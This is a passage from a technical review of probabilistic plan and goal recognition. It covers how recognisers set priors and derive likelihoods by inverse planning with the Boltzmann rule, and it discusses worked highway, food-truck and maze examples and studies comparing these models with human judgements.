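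Most programs of this kind had found far more bad paths than good ones. To fix this, Carroll and Charniak give each path a score as it grows and abandon the path when its score falls below a threshold. The score starts at the current probability of the first clue. A step from an object to a plan that uses it multiplies the score by the plan's prior divided by the object's prior. Suppose that one in 5,000 things in stories is a supermarket and one in 10,000 is a plan to shop at one. The step from supermarket to shopping then halves the score. A step from a more common object lowers the score further, because common objects are poor clues to any particular plan. If one thing in 100 is money, the step from money to supermarket shopping divides the score by 100.

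The score is an upper limit because it assumes the text contains further evidence for the connection. Carroll and Charniak found that explanations without such evidence were bad guesses, and they think the method suits a domain only if such evidence is usually present or the program can tell with little computation when it is missing.

On 25 short test stories, the search returned 747 paths. Further filters reduced these to 109, and a check for missing evidence reduced them to 68. The program then did the full probability calculation, which took about 90 per cent of its running time, and approved 64 of the 68. Approval meant that the evidence made the suggested plans a thousand times as probable as before. The approval rate is a good measure of whether the search wastes effort, but it doesn't show that a human reader would have agreed with the explanations.

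No search can find a plan that isn't in the library, which *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* lists as a general weakness of plan libraries. The posteriors add up to 1 over the plans in the library, so a missing plan effectively has a prior of zero, and its share of the probability goes to the other plans. Suppose Jack leaves the airport an hour later without flying. If the library contains only trips and bombings, the recogniser will assign almost all the probability to a trip on which something went wrong with his flight, and its posteriors won't reveal that a plan is missing. Now add a plan to deliver a bag to a friend who is flying, with a prior one hundredth that of a trip. If one traveller in a thousand leaves without flying, and everyone who delivers a bag does, the probability of a delivery is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or 0.91.

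### Where the priors come from

Charniak and Goldman (1989), in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, call their approach probabilistic but not statistical. They would have liked to collect statistics for their probabilities but had "no idea how to go about doing this", so they had to rely on judgement. Carroll and Charniak define the quantity to be judged in terms of a hypothetical large collection of stories in which someone has identified every plan needed to explain the events. The prior probability of supermarket shopping is the number of supermarket-shopping plans divided by the total number of plans. This gives the modeller a definite quantity to estimate, even without counting the plans.

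It also means that the priors reflect how often plans occur in stories. Murders and treasure hunts are presumably much more common in fiction than in real life, so a recogniser with these priors would overestimate their probability when interpreting real people's actions. Any prior depends in this way on the cases used to set it.

Priors set by judgement may be good enough when the evidence is decisive. Carroll and Charniak found that paths leading to the right explanation usually scored at least ten times as high as the others, and concluded that roughly correct priors were sufficient. With that margin, an error of a factor of two or three in a prior makes little difference, though it matters a great deal when two plans are close, as in the highway example below.

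A recogniser that watches the same agent repeatedly can set its priors by counting how often the agent pursues each goal. Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2021), in *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition*, complain that goal recognisers nearly always include a prior in their equations but then assume that all goals are equally likely. This assumption ignores earlier episodes, although software that helps an elderly person at home, for example, observes the same person pursuing the same goals repeatedly.

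Their program goes through past episodes and infers the goal of each one without using any prior, so that early guesses can't reinforce themselves. It then checks the answer against the true goal. If $C_G$ is the number of times it has counted goal $G$, and there are $n$ possible goals, the prior is

$$P(G) = \frac{k + C_G}{kn + \sum_{G'} C_{G'}}$$

The constant $k$ adds $k$ imaginary episodes for each goal. Without it, a goal the agent had never pursued would have a prior of zero, and no later evidence could raise it. With ten goals, $k = 1$ and a hundred episodes that all had the same goal, that goal's prior is 101/110, or 0.918, and each of the others gets 1/110. The true probability of the constant goal is 1, so the estimate is off by 0.082. Gusmão and colleagues report exactly this error for a package-delivery problem with ten goals when the program observed every action, so smoothing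 seems to account for all of the error. A thousand episodes would reduce the error to 0.009.

They compared equal priors with learned ones for two kinds of agent. One kind always pursued the same goal, and the other pursued a favourite half the time. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the true goal was among the program's top choices:

| Task | Share of actions seen | Equal priors | Learned priors, one constant goal | Learned priors, one favourite goal |
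|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10% | 21.9 | 67.9 | 43.9 |
| Delivering packages | 10% | 62.2 | 100 | 79.6 |
| Moving on a grid | 10% | 71.1 | 98.9 | 73.3 |
| Stacking blocks | 100% | 100 | 100 | 65.6 |

Priors help most when the program has seen little of the agent's behaviour. The learned prior did very badly in the last row, partly because the scoring counted a tie for first place as a success if it included the true goal. With equal priors, an average of 1.5 goals tied for first place in that condition. The learned prior broke the ties, probably in favour of the goal with the highest prior, and was wrong whenever the agent wanted something else.

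The counting procedure ignores episodes in which the program failed to recognise the true goal, so it undercounts goals that are hard to recognise. Checking whether the program was right requires knowing the true goals, so a designer could count those instead.

Equal priors are easy to defend when there is no information about which plan is more likely, but they depend on how the modeller divides up the plans. If a driver's possible plans are to keep lane, shift right or overtake, overtaking gets a prior of 1/3. If the modeller lists overtaking on the left and overtaking on the right separately, the total prior for overtaking rises to 1/2 without any new evidence about drivers.

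### Stories and life

Charniak and Goldman's 1989 paper is about a different kind of prior. They noticed that people jump to conclusions more readily in stories than in life. To adapt their example, suppose a story begins "Jack had to get to work. There was a bicycle in the shed." Most readers would expect Jack to cycle, or at least take the possibility seriously. The same two facts about a real neighbour would hardly change anyone's opinion of how he gets to work, since he could also walk, drive or catch a bus.

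In Charniak and Goldman's theory, each kind of plan has *slots* for the things it uses, such as the vehicle in a journey to work. The mention of a bicycle is evidence about the journey only if that bicycle might be the vehicle. They use $E$ for the prior probability that a mentioned thing is the thing that fills the slot. In a world of $10^{20}$ things, the probability that two arbitrary things are the same is about $10^{-20}$. $E$ is higher in practice because the things an observer sees are usually close together in space and time, which leaves fewer candidates.

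To see how $E$ affects the conclusion, let $c$ mean that Jack cycles and $b$ that the thing in the shed is a bicycle. Let $\beta$ be the prior probability that a thing is a bicycle, which is small. There are two ways for the thing in the shed to be a bicycle. If it is Jack's vehicle for the journey, which has probability $E$, it is a bicycle if and only if he cycles. If it has nothing to do with the journey, it is a bicycle with probability $\beta$ whatever he does. Therefore

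$$P(b \mid c) = E + (1 - E)\beta \qquad\qquad P(b \mid \text{not } c) = (1 - E)\beta$$

Since $E$ is also small, the likelihood ratio in favour of cycling is

$$\frac{P(b \mid c)}{P(b \mid \text{not } c)} = 1 + \frac{E}{(1 - E)\beta} \approx 1 + \frac{E}{\beta}$$

When $E = \beta$, the ratio is 2. If Jack cycles, coincidence and the journey are equally good explanations of the bicycle, and if he doesn't, only coincidence is left. Doubling the odds of an improbable plan roughly doubles its probability. If Jack's prior probability of cycling is 0.01, the results for different settings of $E$ are:

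| $E$ as a multiple of $\beta$ | Likelihood ratio | Probability that Jack cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.020 |
| 25 | 26 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.91 |

Charniak and Goldman treat $E$ as adjustable. The network draws conclusions cautiously, as people do in life, when $E$ is at or below the object's own prior, and behaves more like a reader of stories when $E$ is much higher. They suggest that a reader's belief in such cases is above about 0.2, which here requires $E$ to be about 25 times $\beta$. The same setting has less effect for common objects because their priors are higher, so a pair of shoes in the hall would not make a reader expect Jack to walk.

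The knob reproduces the difference without explaining it. Charniak and Goldman's explanation is that authors choose what to mention, and are more likely to mention things that matter to the characters' plans. Suppose an author is $r$ times as likely to mention an object that has a role in a plan as an arbitrary object. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{role} \mid \text{mention})}{P(\text{role})} = \frac{P(\text{mention} \mid \text{role})}{P(\text{mention})} = r$$

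so the mention itself multiplies $E$ by $r$. If an author mentions one object in a hundred from a scene but half of those with a role in a plan, $r$ is 50. An $E$ of half $\beta$, which is cautious, becomes 25 times $\beta$, and the probability that Jack cycles goes from 0.015 to 0.21.

Charniak and Goldman did not measure $r$. They guessed that it is very large, and said that they had no full theory of why writers mention things. The program they were building at the time used only the real-life setting. Their account also covers only objects that fill slots. In their own counterexample, a couple goes to a restaurant where the menu is in French. A reader expects trouble with the menu, even though it has its usual role in the meal.

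A recogniser should account for how it obtained an observation. If someone selected a fact because it was relevant, the selection is evidence too. A camera on a highway bridge records whatever passes, relevant or not, so a recogniser that uses one should keep $E$ low.

### A prior as an average over contexts

Some of the differences between Jack and his neighbours are visible. He may live next to a bus stop, or it may be raining. A prior that leaves these facts out is an average over them:

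$$P(\text{plan}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{plan} \mid c)$$

Here $c$ runs over the possible contexts. Suppose a driver is in the middle lane of the highway, directly behind the observer's car, and another car blocks the way past on the left 30 per cent of the time. The driver decides to pass on the right with probability 0.115 if the left is blocked and 0.03 if it is free. The plain prior of a pass on the right is then 0.3 × 0.115 + 0.7 × 0.03, or about 0.056.

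A recogniser that can't see the left lane should use the prior, 0.056. One that can see it should instead use 0.115 if the lane is blocked and 0.03 if it is clear. The prior also depends on the traffic. If the left lane were blocked 60 per cent of the time, the prior would rise to 0.081, even if drivers made their decisions in the same way. A prior estimated on one road may therefore mislead on another, while the probabilities given the context have a better chance of carrying over.

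Goldman and colleagues make the same point about their space station. An operator who opens panel 1 and starts generator B could be trying to get more power or to produce more oxygen, since both plans begin with these steps. If the two goals have equal priors, they remain equally likely after these actions. But if the operator has just noticed a drop in the oxygen level, producing oxygen is the better explanation. Goldman and colleagues say that Charniak and Goldman's model can't easily account for the oxygen drop, because it defines its probabilities over the tree of plans and has no natural way to include the state of the world.

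### The car that moves right

Pynadath and Wellman's highway network has that place, and their main example shows how much difference it makes. After the car behind has moved right, the observer takes more and more of the surrounding traffic into account, and the network gives these probabilities for the driver's plan:

| What the recogniser knows | One-lane shift to the right | Pass | Odds of a pass against a shift |
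|---|---|---|---|
| The car was directly behind and moved right | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Also, a car to the observer's left was blocking that side | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Also, no other cars were near | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.56 |

In the first row, the remaining 0.01 belongs to a plan to leave the highway. Every other plan has a probability of zero, because it could not have started with a move to the right.

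The shift is the more probable plan at first because Pynadath and Wellman assume that drivers prefer to pass on the left. A driver who wanted to pass would probably have moved left, so a pass on the right has a low prior. As with Jack at the airport, the action fits both plans equally well, so the odds of 0.55 come almost entirely from the priors for a driver with a car in front.

The second row adds that a car is in the way on the left. A driver who wants to pass can no longer use the preferred side, so some who would have gone left go right instead. The odds of a pass slightly more than double, from 0.55 to 1.15. The invented figures in the previous subsection can reproduce this change. If the prior of a shift to the right is 0.10 regardless of the traffic on the left, the odds are 0.056 / 0.10 before the recogniser observes the left lane and 0.115 / 0.10 after it observes the car. They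 would fall to 0.3 if it observed a free lane instead. Pynadath and Wellman report no figure for a free left lane, but it must lower the probability of a pass in their network too, because the first row averages over both possibilities and a blocked lane raises the probability.

For the third row, the recogniser learns that the six other spaces around the driver were empty, and the odds rise by about another third, to 1.56. Pynadath and Wellman don't say how much each space contributes. The one diagonally ahead on the right probably matters most, since a car there would have got in the way of a pass on that side. Until the recogniser knew that space was empty, it had to allow that a pass on the right might be no more practical than one on the left.

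An observer can use the network to predict the car's next lane instead. After the first observation, the probability is 0.65 that the car will still be in the right-hand lane and 0.34 that it will return to the middle, slightly less than the 0.35 probability of a pass because a passing driver may have to wait for other cars.

With the left blocked, the two lane forecasts are 0.51 and 0.48, but Pynadath and Wellman don't make clear which belongs to which lane. Either reading is consistent with a 0.53 probability of a pass. About 96 per cent of passing drivers come straight back, much as before, if the middle lane has 0.51, and about 91 per cent do if it has 0.48. On the second reading, the most probable plan would be a pass but the most probable next position would be the right-hand lane, so the observer would need to be clear about whether to predict the plan or the position. Pynadath and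 Wellman give no lane forecast for the last situation.

Pynadath and Wellman remark that a recogniser that picked only the most probable plan would change its answer after seeing the car on the left. The change shows why context matters, but the most probable plan alone is a poor basis for driving decisions, because even a 34 per cent chance that a car will cut in ahead is a reason to leave it room.

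The change in the most likely plan also depends on probabilities that Pynadath and Wellman chose. In the first situation, the prior odds of a pass would have to be 1.8 times as high to make it the most likely plan. In the second, they would have to be only 13 per cent lower to make the shift most likely again. Pynadath and Wellman did not check their probabilities against counts of real drivers, so the direction of each change is more reliable than the exact figures.

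### What the agent believes about the context

These results depend on the highway network's assumption that drivers perceive their surroundings perfectly. Without that assumption, the recogniser has to condition on what the driver believes about the left lane and average over its own uncertainty about that belief.

Suppose the recogniser can see a car on the left but is only 60 per cent sure that the driver has seen it. A driver who hasn't seen it thinks the lane is free. With the same invented figures, the probability of a plan to pass on the right is 0.6 × 0.115 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.081, and the odds against a shift are 0.81 instead of 1.15. If the recogniser is certain that the driver hasn't seen the car, the odds are 0.3, the same as if the left lane were empty. Counting the car in that case would assume a reason for passing on the right that the driver doesn't have.

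A false belief has the opposite effect. Suppose the driver saw a car on the left ten seconds ago and hasn't looked since, and that car has now dropped back. The recogniser can see that the lane is free, but the driver is still choosing as if it were blocked. The right odds are 1.15, but a recogniser that relied on its own view of the road would use 0.3. Similarly, on the space station, a drop in oxygen that registers on the recogniser's sensors but not on the operator's display gives the operator no reason to want more oxygen, so the two explanations should remain equally likely.

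Facts the agent doesn't know still matter for predicting the effects of its plan. A driver who hasn't seen a motorcycle can still plan to return to the middle lane, but the motorcycle may prevent the car from getting there.

An agent's beliefs are harder to observe than traffic, but its actions provide some evidence about them. Suppose the left lane is free and one driver in ten wrongly believes it is blocked. These drivers move right with probability 0.10 + 0.115 = 0.215, counting both shifts and passes, and the others with probability 0.13. Seeing the car move right raises the probability of the false belief from 0.10 to 0.0215 / (0.0215 + 0.117), or about 0.16. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe base a general theory of how people understand each other on this kind of inference. They put the prior on the agent's mental states, assume that the agent plans approximately rationally given its beliefs,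 and infer from the observed actions which mental states could have produced them.

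## Deriving likelihoods from the assumption that the agent plans rationally

The highway network's table for the general manoeuvre has 1,536 rows, and in a hand-built model someone has to fill in each one. A modeller can avoid most of that work by assuming that the agent plans rationally. The modeller gives a description of the available actions, their effects and their costs to a *planner*, a program that searches for a low-cost sequence of actions leading to a goal. The recogniser runs the planner for each goal the agent might have, then checks how well the observed actions fit the results. Researchers call this *inverse planning* because it works from actions back to a goal, the reverse of what a planner does.

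### The Boltzmann rule

If agents always took the cheapest option, a single wasted step would rule out a goal completely. The Boltzmann rule allows for wasted steps but makes them improbable. When an agent chooses among options with costs $c_1, \dots, c_n$, it takes option $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-\beta c_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta c_j}}$$

An option's odds against any alternative fall exponentially with its cost, since each extra unit of cost divides them by $e^\beta$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent avoids cost. Suppose that passing on the left takes a driver 5 units of time and effort, and passing on the right takes 6. If $\beta$ is 1, the odds favour the left by 2.7 to 1, so the driver passes on the left with probability 0.73. If $\beta$ is 0.2, that probability is only 0.55, and if $\beta$ is 3, it is 0.95. If $\beta$ is 0, the driver chooses at random, and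 as $\beta$ grows, the driver's choices approach perfect rationality.

### Comparing plans with and without the observed actions

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, apply the rule to whole plans. Let $G$ be a goal and $O$ the observed actions, which may have gaps between them. For each goal, the program takes these steps:

1. Find $c(G, O)$, the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches $G$ and contains the observed actions in the right order.
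2. Find $c(G, \bar{O})$, the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches $G$ and does not contain them.
3. Subtract the second cost from the first to get $D = c(G, O) - c(G, \bar{O})$.
4. Apply the Boltzmann rule to these two options, which gives the likelihood

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(G, O)}}{e^{-\beta c(G, O)} + e^{-\beta c(G, \bar{O})}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta D}}$$

5. Multiply by the goal's prior, then divide by the total over all goals.

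An unmodified planner can do both searches. For each observed action, the program adds a marker to the planning problem that becomes true only if the action occurs after all the earlier observed ones. One search requires the last marker to be true when the plan reaches the goal, which limits it to plans that contain all the observed actions in order, and the other requires the marker to be false, which excludes those plans.

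Now suppose that the car behind moves right, and that its driver wants either to leave at the next exit or to get ahead. With invented costs, the calculation is:

| Goal | Cheapest plan with the move right | Cheapest plan without it | $D$ | Likelihood, $\beta = 1$ | Likelihood, $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at the exit | 5 | 7 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Get ahead | 6 | 5 | +1 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

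A driver who wants the exit but doesn't move right has to drive on to a later one and come back, while a driver who wants to get ahead would do slightly better on the left. With equal priors, the probability of the exit goal is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 0.77, when $\beta$ is 1. It falls to 0.57 when $\beta$ is 0.2.

These costs are invented, just like the entries in a hand-written table, but the planner can adjust them to the situation without a new row for each pattern of traffic. If a car blocks the left lane, a driver who wants to get ahead has more reason to move right, because the alternative is to wait. The cheapest plan without that move might then cost 8 instead of 5. $D$ for that goal becomes −2, the same as for the exit, so the move no longer favours either goal.

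Comparing the best plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan that avoids them can distinguish between goals even when those actions are optimal for all of them. In an example from Ramírez and Geffner, an agent that can move only horizontally or vertically takes one step up. One possible goal is directly above it, and two others are above and to either side. The step lies on a shortest path to all three, so a recogniser that measured only how far the agent had strayed from a shortest path would not distinguish between them. But avoiding the step would add two moves, one aside and one back, to the shortest path to the middle goal, and none to the shortest paths to the others. $D$ is therefore −2 for the middle goal and 0 for the others. With $\beta = 1$ and equal priors, the middle goal gets a posterior of 0.47 and the others 0.27 each.

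*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) uses a ratio instead of a difference. It divides the cost of the best plan for the goal by the cost of the best plan that contains the observations, then applies a Boltzmann rule to the ratio. The ratio doesn't depend on the units of cost, and a two-step detour lowers it much more in a four-step journey than in a hundred-step one. But it would leave the three goals in the last example tied, because the observed step has a ratio of 1 for all of them.

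The cost-difference formula limits how strongly the observed actions can support a goal. The likelihood is 0.5 when $D$ is 0 and at most 1, so even a goal that makes the actions unavoidable is only twice as well supported as one with $D = 0$. There is no limit on how strongly the actions can count against a goal, because the likelihood can be arbitrarily close to 0. The method therefore distinguishes between goals mostly by lowering the probability of those that the actions fit badly.

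The formula also considers only the lowest-cost plan of each kind. Suppose a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one contains the observations. If the agent picks among them at random, the likelihood should be 0.25, but the formula gives 0.5. It also gives 0.5 when three of the four plans contain the observations and the likelihood should be 0.75. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this approximation and say it is reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and the best plans of the two kinds are unique or differ in cost. They also assume that actions have deterministic effects and that the agent and observer both know the starting state completely.

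Their main illustration is a walk across an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations. The walker wanders enough that the route fits no shortest path to any destination, so an earlier method of theirs, which assumed perfect rationality, would have rejected all six, whereas the new method ranks them. After six steps, the route is 3.17 units longer than the best alternative if the destination is A, and 0.83 units longer if it is C. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so C is more than seven times as well supported. After eleven steps, only the true destination, E, remains likely.

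In tests on six planning domains, the quality of the answer depended on the quality of the planner. In one domain, the program had to infer which of 20 words an agent was spelling with lettered blocks. With an optimal planner, which always found a lowest-cost plan, the true word was always among the top-ranked candidates, although an average of six words tied for first place when the program was given only a tenth of the actions. With a fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found, the true word was never top-ranked when the program was given a tenth of the actions, and was top-ranked only 73 per cent of the time when it was given all of them. $D$ is the difference between two costs, so a plan one or two steps longer than necessary can reverse its sign. In another domain, where the agent was a hacker attacking servers, the fast planner did as well as the optimal one.

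The method outputs a distribution over goals, not plans, despite the paper's title. For each goal, the planner also produces a plan that fits the observations. This plan is a reasonable guess at what the agent will do next, but the method doesn't compare different plans for the same goal.

### What $\beta$ stands for and how to choose it

The value of $\beta$ reflects both how rational the agent is and how much the recogniser's model leaves out about the agent. A tired or distracted driver takes worse options more often, and a lower $\beta$ describes that. A driver who dislikes being next to lorries may, without making any mistake, take a route that looks wasteful if the recogniser counts only time. The recogniser then also needs a low $\beta$ to avoid ruling out the true goal. Behaviour alone often can't separate carelessness from an unusual preference.

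The value of $\beta$ depends on the units of cost. If a modeller switches from minutes to seconds, every cost is multiplied by 60, so $\beta$ has to be divided by 60. One way to set $\beta$ by judgement is to estimate how many times as often the agent would choose an option that costs one unit less than another. If the estimate is $k$, then $\beta = \ln k$. For example, if 95 per cent of overtaking drivers go left when both sides are free, and going right costs one unit more, then $k = 95/5 = 19$ and $\beta$ is about 2.9.

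A modeller who has records of agents with known goals can instead choose the value of $\beta$ that makes their recorded choices most probable. A modeller who has no records and little confidence in a single value can average over several. If $\beta$ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.2, the average likelihoods in the highway example are 0.74 for the exit and 0.36 for getting ahead, and the probability of the exit goal is 0.67.

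Setting $\beta$ too high is usually more dangerous than setting it too low. At $\beta = 5$, the exit goal would have a posterior of 0.993 after one lane change. If the modeller had overestimated the cost of passing on the right by two units, the correct $D$ for getting ahead would be −1 and the two goals would be almost equally likely. At $\beta = 0.2$, the same correction lowers the probability of the exit goal only from 0.57 to 0.52.

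### How well inverse planning matches human judgement

Psychologists use the same assumption to explain how people recognise goals. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes the wall had a gap. The researchers told participants that the dot was an alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations differed in their goal positions, paths and pauses.

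The model applies the Boltzmann rule to each step instead of the whole plan. The cost of a step includes the expected cost of the rest of the journey, and the likelihood of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The gap in the wall shows how this provides evidence beyond the dot's current direction. If the wall is solid, going round it is the shortest way to both goal A, in the upper corner, and goal B, in the lower one. If there is a gap, a dot heading for B should go through it, so going round is evidence for A. Suppose the long way round to B costs three units more. Where the routes divide, a dot heading for B is about 400 times as likely to choose the gap as the long way if $\beta$ is 2, and 4.5 times as likely if $\beta$ is 0.5. In mazes with a gap, participants who saw the dot go round rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest steps led equally towards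 both.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a whole path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. Baker and colleagues compared four models with the average ratings:

| Model | Correlation when judging the current goal | Correlation when judging an earlier goal |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change along the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| One fixed goal, possibly with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
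| Whichever goal the last step led towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The simple rule in the last row ignores the path as a whole, yet it did almost as well as the best model. On most paths, the last step points to the same goal as the whole path, so the high correlations are weak evidence that people reason by inverse planning. The better evidence comes from the mazes with a gap, where the last step was ambiguous but the earlier detour was not. There the simple rule rated A and B about equal, while the participants and the planning models rated A higher.

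The fitted value of $\beta$ also depends on what the model assumes about goals. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best with $\beta$ at 0.5 and the changing-goal model with $\beta$ at 2, although both were applied to the same dots. When a dot turned away from its apparent goal, the turn could only be noise under the fixed-goal model, but it could be a change of goal under the other. A low fitted $\beta$ may therefore mean that the recogniser's list of possible goals is too simple.

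### Inferring beliefs and desires together

The maze model assumes that the agent knows the whole maze. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption. In its main example, a student leaves an office to buy lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. There are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near one, but a building hides the far one. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

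The model gives the agent an initial belief $b_0$ about which trucks are where, a set of desires $d$ (a value for each truck), and a field of view. What the agent sees, $v$, depends on the true situation, $w$, and changes the belief to $b_1$. The agent then takes an action, $a$. For a single action, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(b_0, b_1, d, v, w \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1, d)\,P(b_1 \mid v, b_0)\,P(v \mid w)\,P(b_0, d, w)$$

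The Boltzmann rule provides the first factor, and the others describe how the agent updates its beliefs, what it can see, and the prior.

The recogniser has to infer beliefs and desires together because the effect of each on the agent's actions depends on the other. Suppose the student values Korean food at 6 and Mexican food at 10, and going straight to the Korean truck yields 5 after subtracting the effort of walking. Looking round the building first yields 7 if the Mexican truck is there and 1 if it isn't. The detour is worthwhile only if the student puts the probability that the Mexican truck is there above two thirds. If Mexican food is worth 20, that threshold falls to one in four. The detour alone is therefore evidence about the combination of belief and desire, since it fits either a confident student with a mild preference for Mexican food or a doubtful one with a strong preference.

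Baker and colleagues compared the model with the ratings of 16 people on 73 such scenes. In a second experiment, participants couldn't see where three food carts were. They knew the agent's order of preference and had to infer the carts' positions from the agent's search. The correlations with average human judgements were:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
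| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The agent always knows the true situation | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| A rule based on the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing beliefs from the model also made its inferences about desires worse, as the lunch example suggests. The simple movement rule did as well as the full model on beliefs, but it had ten weights fitted to the participants' ratings, and its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each. The second experiment is harder for such a rule and probably gives the stronger result.

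Baker and colleagues left five other scenes out of the first analysis because no rational agent would have acted as the agent in them did, so the 0.91 applies only to behaviour that makes sense. They also chose $\beta$ to fit the participants' ratings. The resulting value, 2.5 in the first experiment, describes how much error people expect from an agent, and it may not be the right value for recognising what real agents want.

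### Agents that plan badly

Real agents often plan badly. They start before they have thought things through, run into obstacles they could have foreseen, and sometimes fail. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) argues that Boltzmann noise is the wrong way to model this, because it assumes the agent knows the best plan but sometimes slips when carrying it out, whereas many mistakes come from the planning itself.

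The cost-difference method rules out an agent's true goal when the agent's own actions make that goal unreachable. Suppose a driver who wants the next exit pulls out to overtake a lorry, gets stuck beside it and misses the exit. No plan that reaches the exit contains these actions, so $c(G, O)$ is infinite, the likelihood is zero, and the recogniser rules out the exit as the driver's goal. If the model instead assumes that one in ten exit-bound drivers plans only as far as getting past the lorry, and so overtakes, while six in ten other drivers overtake there, the likelihood ratio is 6 to 1 against the exit. With equal priors, the exit goal keeps a probability of 0.14.

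Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model an agent that plans only part of the way to its goal. The agent draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it will examine before it stops searching. The budget averages 38 states with the settings in most of their experiments. The agent searches towards its goal until the budget runs out, then follows the partial plan it has found to a promising state. It searches again when it gets there or if something unexpected happens. The agent uses a version of the Boltzmann rule to choose which state to examine next, so its planning is random, but it follows the resulting partial plan exactly.

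The recogniser simulates many such agents with different goals and budgets, and gives more weight to those whose behaviour matches the observations. In one test, an agent has to collect a gem from a maze in which each key opens only one door. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without realising that it should have collected two other keys first. It can no longer reach the blue gem, but the recogniser still infers that this was its goal.

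Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the agent's goal at intervals on ten such paths, six of which involved mistakes or failure. Their model's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for a model that worked out the best action in every state and added Boltzmann noise. When an agent turned back to fetch a forgotten key, the Boltzmann model still gave the wrong gem a higher probability, because under its assumptions reversing earlier steps is fairly ordinary noise. The study was a small pilot, but the explanation for the difference is convincing.

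Similarity to people isn't the same as accuracy. The comparison model above was a special version with access to the test paths in advance, which let it concentrate its computation on the relevant states. Three quarters of the way along each path, the two models ranked the true goal first in these percentages of cases:

| Task | Bounded planner | Boltzmann noise, paths known in advance | Boltzmann noise, no advance knowledge |
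|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67 | 86 | 92 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 74 | 80 | 33 |
| Spelling with blocks | 91 | 96 | 56 |
| Computer intrusion | 87 | 100 | 5 |

By that stage the bounded planner was less accurate than the Boltzmann model with advance knowledge in all four tasks. It easily beat the realistic version of the Boltzmann model in the three larger tasks, mainly because that version couldn't finish computing good actions for so many states. So the bounded planner's practical advantage is largely that it needs less computation. The test also favoured it, since the imperfect paths came from simulated agents of the kind it assumes. On paths that five people produced, it was right 79 per cent of the time in the gem maze and 73 per cent in the spelling task.

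The model still requires assumptions about the agent's mistakes, but it replaces one parameter with several, for the budget, the randomness of the search and how the agent estimates distances. It also assumes a short list of final goals and doesn't represent a hierarchy of goals and subgoals.

### Planning-based recognition in 2026

*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) brings that hierarchy into a planning-based recogniser. The modeller lists *methods* for breaking each task into smaller ones, down to individual actions. An earlier recogniser of this kind could only accept or reject a goal. If someone making soup picked up a plate, and no method for making soup included that action, the recogniser rejected soup as the goal, however well the other actions fitted.

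Zhang and colleagues turn the hierarchy into a likelihood in three stages. The agent first chooses methods by the Boltzmann rule, using, for example, a method's number of subtasks as its cost. It then carries out the resulting actions, choosing at random whenever more than one could come next. Finally, the recogniser sees some part of what the agent has done so far. Suppose the space-station operator who wants more power can either cut consumption in three steps or start a generator in two. With $\beta = 1$, the operator cuts consumption with probability 0.27. Opening the panel has to come first, and the two experiments can follow in either order, so each of the two complete sequences for cutting consumption has a probability of about 0.13.

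The recogniser usually doesn't know how far through the plan the agent is, so it averages over the possibilities, which favours shorter plans. If a four-step plan and a nine-step plan both begin with the observed actions, and every stopping point is equally likely, the shorter plan has twice the likelihood, because it has five possible stopping points (including the start) and the longer one has ten. Zhang and colleagues also extend the model so that a stray action, such as picking up the plate, lowers a goal's probability without reducing it to zero. Their program recognised goals better than the earlier one on two standard sets of problems. The program still depends on a list of methods, which brings back some of the work of writing a plan library.

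Other researchers have used more realistic measures of effort. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, model an agent with a body that handles blocks or crosses an obstacle course. Their planner chooses actions, works out the limb movements with some random error, and simulates how gravity moves the objects. It measures a plan's effort by the kinetic energy of its movements. In one example, the agent can lift a single red block and let the blocks resting on it fall into the right places, which takes less energy than moving each by hand. A planner without physics can't find that plan, so it would treat lifting the red block first as a poor choice.

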